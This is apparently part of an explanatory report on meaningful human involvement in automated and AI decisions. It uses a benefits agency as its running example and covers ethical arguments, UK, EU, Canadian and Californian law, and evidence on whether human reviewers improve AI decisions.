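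Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. For the AI system's responsibility, the paper's abstract reports no change, but its results section gives a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone.

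People can feel responsible for an outcome without being responsible for it. In the study by Faas and colleagues, participants with two or more available actions felt more responsible for the last crash than those with one, although nobody could have prevented it. They may have been thinking partly of real mistakes on earlier flights. But the result suggests that adding a second button could lead an overseer to accept blame for a failure that neither button could prevent. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. Their participants were not trained overseers and the crashes had no real consequences, so the effect may differ among professionals.

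Leaving a person to take the blame for decisions they can't control, known as a moral crumple zone, is worse than openly replacing them. When a system visibly decides by itself, an affected person can at least complain to the organisation that chose it. An organisation that wants a person to be responsible for a decision should give them enough time, information and authority to change the result. If it can't, it should say that the system decides and name someone who answers for the system.

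### What the agency owes the person it decides about

A claimant may know who is responsible and still object to having a machine decide. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) puts this objection in terms of dignity. It calls for a genuine human in the loop for all consequential decisions about people's rights and well-being, including those about credit, health care, jobs, criminal justice and essential services.

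The argument from dignity goes back to Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as a means to an end. Huq mentions a 2006 case in which Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. The court held that this would treat people as objects and strip them of their rights. It is much harder to say when a benefits decision treats people as objects. According to Huq, a survey found five meanings of "dignity" in US Supreme Court opinions alone. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) accepts dignity as a limit on automated decisions but concedes that nobody has worked out how to assess it.

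Two narrower duties, to give reasons and to give a hearing, are easier to apply. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws its argument for giving reasons partly from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw. An official who gives reasons treats the person as able to judge them, while coercion without reasons "denies our moral agency and our political standing". Having to give reasons also matters for officials, who exercise their own judgement by acting on those reasons. If an AI system writes the reasons and a referee signs them, the explanation the claimant receives may not be anyone's actual reason for the decision.

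A hearing matters because the affected person may know something the decision-maker doesn't. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. When Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance, an automated background check wrongly flagged her and the agency refused her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq nevertheless doubts that these duties create a right to a human decision. It can be humiliating to appear before a hurried official who openly discusses your failings and may dislike you, and a machine might spare welfare recipients some of that. Public bodies often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court refuses to hear an appeal. Designers build the reasons for a machine's decisions in beforehand, and another program may explain them better than an official could. Huq suspects that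 the remaining objection is a taste for dealing with people, which the next generation may not share.

The point about humiliation is a good reason to let claimants choose how to put their case, but not to take away their chance to see a person. The point about built-in reasons is weaker. Even if the designers had excellent reasons for checking every claim with a sudden rise in pay, the care worker would still not know which figure the agency had used for March, and she needs that figure to show that it is wrong.

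These duties therefore apply mainly to decisions that refuse or take away something, especially when they depend on facts the person could correct. They hardly apply to approving a claim in full. An assisting officer satisfies them only by considering what the claimant says and being able to change the outcome. AI systems can now do some of this too, since a system that reads a hearing transcript can take in a claimant's story, unlike a simple risk score. This weakens the practical case for having a person listen every time, but there is still a case for giving the claimant access to someone with the authority to admit that the agency was wrong.

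### When the rule does not fit

Even a claimant who gets a hearing may find that the system correctly applied a rule that makes no sense in their case. A model learns patterns that hold for most people, and those who don't fit them suffer as a result. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that respect for people as individuals requires the decision-maker to seriously consider that a person may be an exception, though it need not decide in their favour.

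Huq replies that whether a human reviewer has anything new to consider depends on the kind of law. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule. It fixes the relevant facts in advance, so a reviewer has nothing new to weigh even if the driver had an unusual reason for going faster. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, which leaves room for facts that nobody foresaw, though even a standard may turn into a set of fixed rules once officials have applied it thousands of times. Huq adds that if the person is really hoping for mercy, nobody has a right to it.

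At the benefits agency, rules largely determine the size of an overpayment. Whether the care worker should repay it may depend on a standard, such as whether she could reasonably have noticed the clerk's mistake. The argument for discretion applies to this second question, and it requires a person to judge the case, because an officer who only confirms the machine's result is still applying a rule that doesn't fit.

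Huq comes close to accepting this. He denies a general right to a human decision, but he also says that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, including many that courts now make. The remaining disagreement is partly about how many public decisions are pure predictions. But Huq presents the restriction as a technical limit, so it could weaken as AI systems improve, unlike the demand that someone answer for the decision.

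Decisions about fault raise a separate problem, which Huq explains with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend believes it is blue because she walks past and sees it. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have known, but the owner would still have believed it was blue.

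Suppose nine in ten claimants with a certain pattern of earnings have hidden income. The agency can reasonably use the pattern to choose which claims to check, because it is only predicting where a check will be worthwhile. But the pattern is a poor reason to conclude that a particular claimant hid income, because the agency would conclude the same if she had been honest. A penalty on that basis would not deter anyone either, since honest people with the same pattern would also receive it.

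Huq doubts that this gives the individual a complaint, because deterrence is the state's interest. But an honest claimant surely has a complaint if her honesty could not have affected the result. Huq is right, though, that the remedy is evidence about the individual. A machine can use that evidence, and an officer won't necessarily do so. For findings of fault, involving an officer helps only if the officer examines that evidence.

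### The case for letting the system decide

A drawback of human discretion is that different people use it differently. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, where judgements err in the same direction, from noise, where judgements that should agree are scattered. Two officers may read the same file and reach different decisions, so a claimant's debt depends on which officer handles the file. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same data, but a language model may not, so an agency cannot assume that every AI system removes noise.

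Huq gives a real example from American courts. Federal sentencing guidelines bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. One study found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could serve six months longer. Some research also found that racial disparities increased. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers made statistical predictions of reoffending less accurate by overriding them.

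When an automated system makes fewer errors than people do, there is a moral argument for replacement as well as a practical one. Suppose the system would wrongly refuse 100 eligible claimants a month and the officers would wrongly refuse 300. If the agency keeps the officers, 200 more people each month go without money they are entitled to, and it is hard to justify to them having a person decide. The argument applies to decisions made in large numbers where it is possible to find out later who was right. It also counts against having a person assist the system if that person's changes make the results worse.

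Huq extends the argument to appeals. Human reviewers may reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones. People with more money or education may be more likely to appeal, and some will not deserve to win. When they do win, others are harmed, such as a needy applicant who doesn't get the benefit, or the victim of a crime that bail should have prevented. Money spent on individual appeals could instead pay for tests and repairs that improve every decision. Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", broadly one from a system that has sound training data and meets the usual performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* similarly asks for better decisions, whether from people or machines.

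In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to inferring from people's flaws that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that the comparison leaves out. In sentencing, for example, when two judges disagree there may be no correct sentence to compare theirs with, and a system that gave everyone the harsher sentence would be consistent but not necessarily fair. Consistency can also make a mistake worse. The health-care software that predicted cost instead of need made the same kind of mistake for all its patients, whereas individual doctors might at least have made different ones.

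The evidence about overrides also has little bearing on a case like Taylor's. A probation officer who overrides a prediction is making a rival forecast, which people often do badly, whereas Taylor needed someone to check whether a record was right. In Allegheny County, screeners who could open the original records caught some of the tool's errors but missed many. This suggests limiting what reviewers may change, for example by letting them correct facts freely but requiring strong reasons for departing from a prediction.

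Huq also asks too much of people like Taylor in preferring to repair the system. An improved background check next year would not give her somewhere to live now. Huq answers that a mistake is not always a wrong, since criminal courts accept some risk of convicting innocent people. But those courts also hear appeals. Appeals can show an agency which parts of its system need repair, and Huq grants that individual reviews can help with that. The worry about who appeals is fair, but the agency could address it by having officers check a random sample of refusals, including those nobody disputes.

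Supporters of automation also argue that it treats people equally, because a formula applies the same test to everyone. But someone still has to decide which people count as alike. A formula that treats irregular hours as suspicious applies equally to all claimants but mostly affects shift workers. Huq notes that the usual ways of measuring false alarms conflict, so making one equal between groups generally makes another unequal. Automation makes an agency write its test down, which helps others to criticise it, but the agency still has to defend its choice of test.

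Speed can be a reason to leave people out of a decision altogether. When two aircraft are about to collide, the normal policy is for pilots to defer to the automatic avoidance system. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that involving a person does not guarantee effective control over systems that work far faster than people can. In such emergencies, people have to exercise control beforehand, through the system's design and prior checks.

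Delays of weeks can do harm too, as when someone is waiting for unemployment benefit. But these delays often come from a shortage of staff, which an agency could also address by hiring. Speed matters most to claimants when their claim is approved, so an agency could pay clear claims automatically and have officers spend the time saved on refusals. It has less reason to hurry demands for repayment.

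Making decisions faster and cheaper also encourages organisations to make more of them. An agency that needs an officer for each demand can send only so many. Without that limit, it might pursue thousands of small debts it would once have ignored. Huq discusses the same effect with armed drones, where keeping a person involved might limit their use. Huq thinks this can justify keeping people in a particular process but does not give each individual a right to a human decision. That seems correct, and an agency could limit the number of demands in other ways.

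### What the arguments rule out

Public figures usually say which subjects should stay under human control. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must always have "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". He also opposed legal personhood for AI systems because it could leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". According to Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, he warned that a person on a target list or in a border-control database risks becoming "a mere data point". In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called for humans to keep control of AI.

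A list of subjects is easy to understand, but one case can involve several kinds of decision. The benefits agency makes at least five kinds, and the ethical arguments restrict some much more than others.

| Decision | What the arguments rule out | What they leave to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a clear claim | Using a system that nobody understands or answers for | Whether automatic payment causes more mistakes than officers do |
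| Choosing claims to check | Choosing by something that merely tends to accompany overpayment, such as irregular hours | Whether the system or the officers find more real overpayments |
| Calculating a debt | Taking money before the claimant has seen the figures and had a chance to correct them | Whether officers who check the sums remove more errors than they add |
| Finding that a claimant hid income | Relying on statistics alone, or on an officer who has no time to read the file | What information and how much time an officer needs |
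| Waiving a debt | Applying a fixed rule when nobody has the authority to make an exception | Whether guidance or training makes officers more consistent |

For the first three decisions, the agency could let the system act alone and have an officer review any result a claimant disputes. If tests then showed that officers reversed more correct results than wrong ones, the agency would have good reason to restrict officers to correcting facts, but not to end the reviews, because some claimants would still know things the system did not.

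## What the law requires of the person in the process

How laws on automated decisions apply depends mostly on whether a person really took part. A designer should find out early whether a planned system would count as making solely automated decisions, because that determines what else the organisation must provide and, in some places, whether it may use the system at all. The organisation's own description doesn't settle this. For example, an agency may regard its software as advice to officers, but a regulator who looks at how the officers use it may conclude that the software is making the decisions.

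### United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

Until February 2026, UK law, like European Union law, banned machines from making important decisions about people on their own, with narrow exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that ban with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes the new scheme as more permissive and based on safeguards. The scheme applies only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026.

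Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or affects them to a similar degree.

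When a decision is both significant and solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Under Article 22B, an organisation can use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The benefits agency could therefore automate many claims by providing these safeguards, but a disability claim involves health data, so it would also have to meet one of the Article 22B conditions.

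The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Providing a "reject" button that nobody ever presses might meet that standard, though it would not satisfy Article 22A. Police forces can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as practicable.

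Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore relax or tighten the test without passing a new Act.

### The regulator's criteria for meaningful involvement

The Act does not define "meaningful". In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, proposed criteria in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The table applies the five criteria in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) to an officer at the benefits agency.

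| Criterion | An officer who meets it | An officer who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Reviews the flag before the agency demands money | Reviews it after the letter has gone out |
| Influence | Can change what happens to the claimant | Adds comments that nobody acts on |
| Authority | Can cancel the debt | Must ask a manager, who always follows the flag |
| Training | Knows that the system does badly on self-employed people | Knows only which button to press |
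| Relevant data | Reads the earnings records behind the flag | Sees only a risk score |

The reviewer should meet the criteria for every decision, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part. In the ICO's view, spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system, merely entering the data, or reviewing a decision only after a complaint does not count as the required involvement. In one ICO example, a bank's system uses a customer's spending profile to decide whether to offer a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The decision is still solely automated, because review on request is one of the safeguards for such decisions.

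The guidance also excludes some automatic results from its definition of a decision. For example, a shop that accepts only certain payment cards is applying a rule that a person has already set, without evaluating the customer. By the same reasoning, a bank that blocks every payment with a fraud score above 0.9 is probably making an automated decision, because the score comes from evaluating the customer's spending.

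Approving a benefit has a legal effect just as refusing one does, so the agency needs the four safeguards even for clear claims that it pays automatically. The legal requirement therefore covers more decisions than the ethical case for human review, which is weak when claimants get everything they asked for. It is less certain whether the safeguards apply to choosing which claims to check. A flag that only leads an officer to open a file may have no significant effect on the claimant, but one that suspends the payment almost certainly does.

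The criteria are not yet final. In a July 2026 timetable, the ICO expected to publish the finished guidance in winter 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The Information Commission replaced the ICO as regulator on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

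The new regulator has so far kept its predecessor's view. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* says the November report repeats that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules. The regulator must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gives 2027 as the earliest likely date for it to take effect. Courts will have to take the code into account, so it will carry more weight than the guidance.

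### Employers who thought they had decision support

The ICO's recruitment study, *Recruitment rewired*, shows how the test works in practice. ICO staff spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, these employers used automated tools mainly for jobs with many applicants and for candidates with short CVs, such as graduates. The tools scored application forms, behavioural games, psychometric tests and interview answers. In one example, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles and assesses the personality of everyone who meets the basic requirements.

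Most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. They told the regulator that hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage by hand. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence often suggested that managers focused on the best scores and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. They either approved the low scores without real thought or did not get involved at all.

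One case study describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager starts with the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job can therefore receive legally different kinds of decision, depending on whether a person judged them.

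Because employers did not realise they were making automated decisions, they had not set up the required safeguards, and they usually gave applicants information that was too general. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, though, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on. The ICO did not object to automatic yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK, because these apply a fixed rule without evaluating the person.

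The study relied on voluntary conversations and was not an audit. It did not count how many candidates managers rejected without reading their applications, or look at outcomes, so it cannot show whether any good applicants lost jobs this way. It also did not test the employers' reports of faster hiring and better staff retention. Still, employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are unlikely to be the most careless, and the ICO cites a survey of 1,000 personnel and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

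Reading 10,000 applications for five minutes each would take one person more than 830 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and employers buy these tools to avoid that work. The regulator gives them a choice between providing the safeguards and making sure that a person really considers each candidate.

The benefits agency faces the same choice. If its system flags 2,000 claims a month, its officers' 480 hours allow about 14 minutes per flag, but a proper check takes 30. They could check 960 properly and approve the rest at a glance, but those 1,040 would then be solely automated decisions. The agency could instead flag fewer claims, hire more officers, or acknowledge that the system decides and provide the safeguards.

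### European Union: when a score is already a decision

EU law still bans, by default, significant decisions about people based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions, except when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable protections, or made with the person's explicit consent. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* explains that an organisation relying on an exception must still provide safeguards, including meaningful human intervention. Routinely approving the system's recommendations is unlikely to count as meaningful intervention.

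The EU's Court of Justice broadened the application of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely the applicant was to repay. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had produced the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, claimed the details were a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

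The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because applicants could then demand an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

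An organisation that supplies scores therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just because someone else makes the formal decision. If a contractor scored claims for a benefits agency in the EU and officers nearly always followed the scores, the contractor could itself be making automated decisions about claimants. The Court did not say how often people must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. Frequent agreement might only mean that the scores are good, so the agency should record what else its officers considered.

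The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to Uber in August 2026. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch one, Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all and fined Uber €824,990,000. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports this would be the second-largest fine under the GDPR. Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews, so the outcome may depend partly on what those reviews involved.

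Employers may be the next to face enforcement. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen automated recruitment decisions for coordinated enforcement in 2027.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the system itself. It lists some systems as high-risk, including many hiring tools and systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. A system can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision.

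The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard the output or decide not to use the system. The text reprinted by activemind.legal includes the power to override or reverse an output and to stop the system safely.

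The company that supplies the system must build it so that overseers can do these things, and the organisation that uses it must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not generally require overseers to judge each case. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other systems, it may be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to intervene. A system can therefore satisfy Article 14 and still make solely automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits.

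A person can also be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and so does not properly address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can warn clearly about over-reliance, but the agency that buys the software sets the workload and may give its officers 14 minutes per flag.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.

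Systems already in use by the relevant date generally need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This unfortunately gives agencies a reason to start using systems before the relevant date. A benefits agency that starts using a system in November 2027 could have more than two and a half years to comply, while one that starts a month later would have to comply from the first day.

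### Canada: the greater the impact, the more a person must do

Canada's federal government sets its requirements on a sliding scale. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as amended in June 2025, covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it, so adding a reviewer does not exempt a system from the rules.

Before using such a system, a federal department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores risk based on the algorithm, the data, the kind of decision and the people it affects. It also gives points for measures that reduce the risk, such as letting staff override the system and giving people a way to challenge the result. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for these measures can take 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines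 the impact level.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and difficult to reverse | People take part at defined points, and a person makes the final decision |
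| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible | The same as level III |

Requirements for training and outside review also increase with the level.

If the benefits agency were a Canadian federal body, its system could easily fall near the boundary between levels II and III. The system uses personal data, learns from past cases and affects people with little money. A refund can reverse a mistaken debt, but it may come too late for someone who has already missed a rent payment. At a hypothetical risk score of 58%, the system would be at level III, and an officer would have to make the final decision on every debt. If the agency earned enough points for its protective measures, the score would fall by 15%, to about 49%, which would put the system at level II and allow it to decide alone.

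The deduction rewards useful protections, but it can also remove the requirement for a human decision. A few questionnaire answers could determine whether an officer has to judge the care worker's case, so someone outside the project should check those answers.

### California: a definition that excludes real reviewers

California's privacy regulator wrote rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. The state approved them in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions. The rules do not cover government bodies, such as state benefits agencies.

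The rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Earlier drafts also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision, but the final version does not.

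A business covered by the rules must tell people about the technology before using it, explain on request how it reached a decision, and generally let them opt out. It does not have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Some uses in hiring and in allocating work are also exempt from the opt-out if the technology works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

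### What each set of rules rewards

These rules give organisations different reasons to involve a person, and different temptations to add one who does little.

| Rules | What a genuine reviewer changes | Temptation to add a token reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The four safeguards are no longer compulsory | Moderate, but strong when sensitive data would otherwise prevent automation |
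| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The ban no longer applies | Strong, though regulators and courts look at what reviewers really do |
| EU AI Act | The system usually remains high-risk | Weak as a way out, but naming an overseer may look like compliance |
| Canadian directive | The system remains covered, but can meet the requirement at levels III and IV | Strong at levels III and IV |
| California's rules | The rules on automated decisions no longer apply | Strong, since one reviewer removes several duties |

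The UK goes furthest in letting organisations use safeguards instead of a human reviewer. An organisation with too few staff for real reviews can usually admit this, automate the decision and let people challenge it. Article 22 of the GDPR allows this only when one of its exceptions applies, so organisations have more reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. Canada also rewards safeguards with the 15% deduction, but this only helps systems near a boundary between levels.

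Under both the British and Californian rules, a claimant whose case an officer has genuinely considered loses the specific rights that come with an automated decision, even if the officer got it wrong. Other laws may still provide an appeal, but a rejected job applicant often has little else to rely on.

The simplest solution is to provide the safeguards whether or not a person is involved. If a British regulator later concludes that an agency's reviews were a formality, the claimants will already have had an explanation and a chance to object. In the EU, safeguards would not make a prohibited decision lawful, so an agency also needs either a valid exception or genuine reviews. Even genuine reviews may not improve the decisions, because an officer can meet every legal criterion and still overrule the system mostly when it is right.

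## Testing whether the person, the AI or the pair decides best

To find out whether its officers improve decisions, the benefits agency has to compare three arrangements on the same kind of case: the officer alone, the AI system alone, and the officer with the system's recommendation. Suppose officers alone get 80% of a set of test claims right, the system alone gets 88%, and officers who see its recommendations get 84%. The supplier can truthfully say that its product made the officers 4 percentage points more accurate, but the agency would have made fewer mistakes by using the system alone.

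Researchers call it augmentation when the pair decides better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair decides better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation is the right standard when a person must decide for legal or ethical reasons, since the agency then can't use the AI alone. An agency that is free to use the AI alone should require synergy or some other benefit that justifies the officers' time, such as giving the claimant a hearing.

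### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a small correction for small samples. This puts experiments that measured different things on one scale. If test scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would mean that the pair scored 2.3 points lower on average than whatever it was compared with.

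| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

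People usually did better with AI advice, but the pair usually did worse than the better partner alone. This comparison was significantly more favorable to pairs on creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, than on choosing among options. But there were only 34 results for creative tasks, and their confidence interval includes zero, so they don't show that pairs beat both partners.

The pair's performance depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. One of the pooled studies used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at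 judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, although much research has gone into both. Nearly all the experiments had the AI recommend a complete answer and a person make the final choice. Only three divided the task between the person and the AI from the start, which is too few to show whether that works better.

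These averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and the experimenters chose tasks that may not resemble real work. Choosing the better partner, the person or the AI, after seeing the scores also slightly overstates how well that partner performs, because some of its lead will be luck. An agency can avoid this by using one set of claims to pick the stronger partner and another to compare that partner with the pair.

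The AI systems in these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, are also much less capable than current ones. If the pattern still holds, adding a person will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves. But people may treat a system that is nearly always right differently from one that is right 73% of the time, and these experiments can't show how. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro advises organisations to measure how well their current arrangements work, because many may be overestimating them.

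### The arithmetic of overrides

For a yes-or-no decision, the pair and the AI alone give different answers only when the officer overrides the AI's recommendation. Overriding a wrong recommendation makes the pair's decision correct, and overriding a right one makes it wrong.

Let r be the share of all cases that the officer overrides, and q the share of those overrides in which the AI was wrong. The pair gains rq and loses r(1 − q), so:

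accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the AI = rq − r(1 − q) = r(2q − 1)

Overriding the AI raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases the officers override. Suppose they override 100 of 1,000 recommendations, an override rate r of 10%. If the AI was wrong in 40 of those cases, the officers correct 40 mistakes but make 60 new ones, and accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If it was wrong in 70, they make only 30 new mistakes, and accuracy rises by 4 points.

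Improving on an AI's accuracy by overriding it gets harder as the AI improves. A system that is 95% accurate makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If officers override 100 of its recommendations, at best they correct all 50 mistakes and reverse 50 correct decisions, so accuracy stays at 95%. To gain anything, they must override fewer than 100 and be right more than half the time, while an override picked at random would be right only 5% of the time.

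In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters judged from 44 job applications which candidates were good at maths. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the experiment's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI and 74.4% of the time with an AI that was 85% accurate. Recruiters using that AI were therefore over 10 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. If they overrode a fifth of its recommendations, the formula implies that fewer than one in four of those overrides was correct.

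Collins concludes that recruiters should not take part in simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right for this task, in which recruiters guessed a hidden test score from an application alone. A real hiring manager can also phone a referee or notice that a career gap has a good explanation, which recruiters in the experiment could not do.

The formula needs two changes in practice. With more than two options, an officer may replace one wrong answer with another, so the gain is the share of cases the officer corrects minus the share the officer changes from right to wrong. When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the agency has to count overrides in each direction separately.

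Suppose the agency considers a wrongful demand for money three times as bad as a missed overpayment. Officers cancel 100 of the demands the system recommends, and in 40 of those cases the claimant owed nothing. The cancellations lowered accuracy, because 60 of them were wrong, but they prevented 120 units of harm (40 wrongful demands at 3 units each) and caused only 60 (60 missed overpayments at 1 unit each).

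More generally, cancelling a demand is worthwhile if q is greater than the cost of a missed overpayment divided by the sum of the two costs, which here is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. When an officer sends a demand that the system advised against, the threshold is 75%. The agency should set the ratio of the two costs before it sees the results, because almost any pattern of overrides looks good under some ratio.

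### Outcomes that nobody sees

To calculate q, the agency must know whether the AI was wrong, which it often can't. A judge who keeps someone in jail before trial never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. An agency that pays a claim without checking it never learns whether it overpaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label.

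Outcomes from similar cases can't safely fill the gap. A judge may release one of two defendants with the same age and criminal record but jail the other for threatening a witness, a threat the data don't show. What the released defendant does is then little evidence of what the jailed one would have done.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoid this problem by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the AI's advice. The groups with and without advice should then contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released, even though nobody can identify them all. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, the judge must be wrongly holding fewer of them.

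In an invented example, each group has 1,000 defendants.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 620 |
| Released, new crime | 150 | 160 |
| Not released, outcome unknown | 250 | 220 |

With advice, the judge wrongly released 10 more people. The judge also released 20 more people who stayed out of trouble, so 20 fewer such people were held. On balance, the advice prevented 10 mistakes. We can calculate this without knowing how many of the 250 or 220 people held would have committed a crime.

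This method gives the exact difference, apart from sampling error, between how well the person decides alone and how well the pair decides. It can give only a range for the AI alone, because the AI would have released some people whom the judge held, and no one observed what they would have done if released. The range runs from the best to the worst possible outcomes in those cases. It gets narrower as the judge and the AI agree more often.

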